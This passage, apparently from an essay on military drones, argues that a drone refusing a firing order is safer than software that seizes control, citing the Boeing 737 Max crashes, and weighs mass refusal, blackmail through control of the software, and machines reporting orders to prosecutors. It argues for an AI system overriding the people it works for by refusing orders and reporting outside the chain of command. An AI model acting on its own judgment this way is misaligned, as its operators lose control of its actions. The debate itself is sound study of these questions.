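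People can usually correct a machine that only withholds force by overruling it, switching it off or doing the job themselves. Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which takes over when a pilot makes a mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. In the two crashes that led to the grounding, software acting on false sensor readings kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died. That software took control from the pilots, which is far more dangerous than declining to act. A drone that won't fire leaves the soldiers on the ground with the same choices they would have had without it.

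The argument that machines need little trust to withhold force holds only while there are enough soldiers on the ground to act when a machine wrongly refuses. If an army had replaced most of its people with machines, a mass refusal could leave the country undefended, and whoever controlled the software could blackmail the government by threatening one.

A machine could also report the order to someone outside the chain of command, such as a prosecutor. Reporting requires more trust in the machine than silence does, because a false report can ruin an innocent officer, but a person can check the report before anyone acts on it. The law should specify in advance who receives these reports, so that the machine doesn't choose.

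The drones above the square should hold their fire and tell headquarters and the lieutenant that they are doing so. They can keep their cameras on the man who supposedly has a gun and send the pictures to the lieutenant's marksman.
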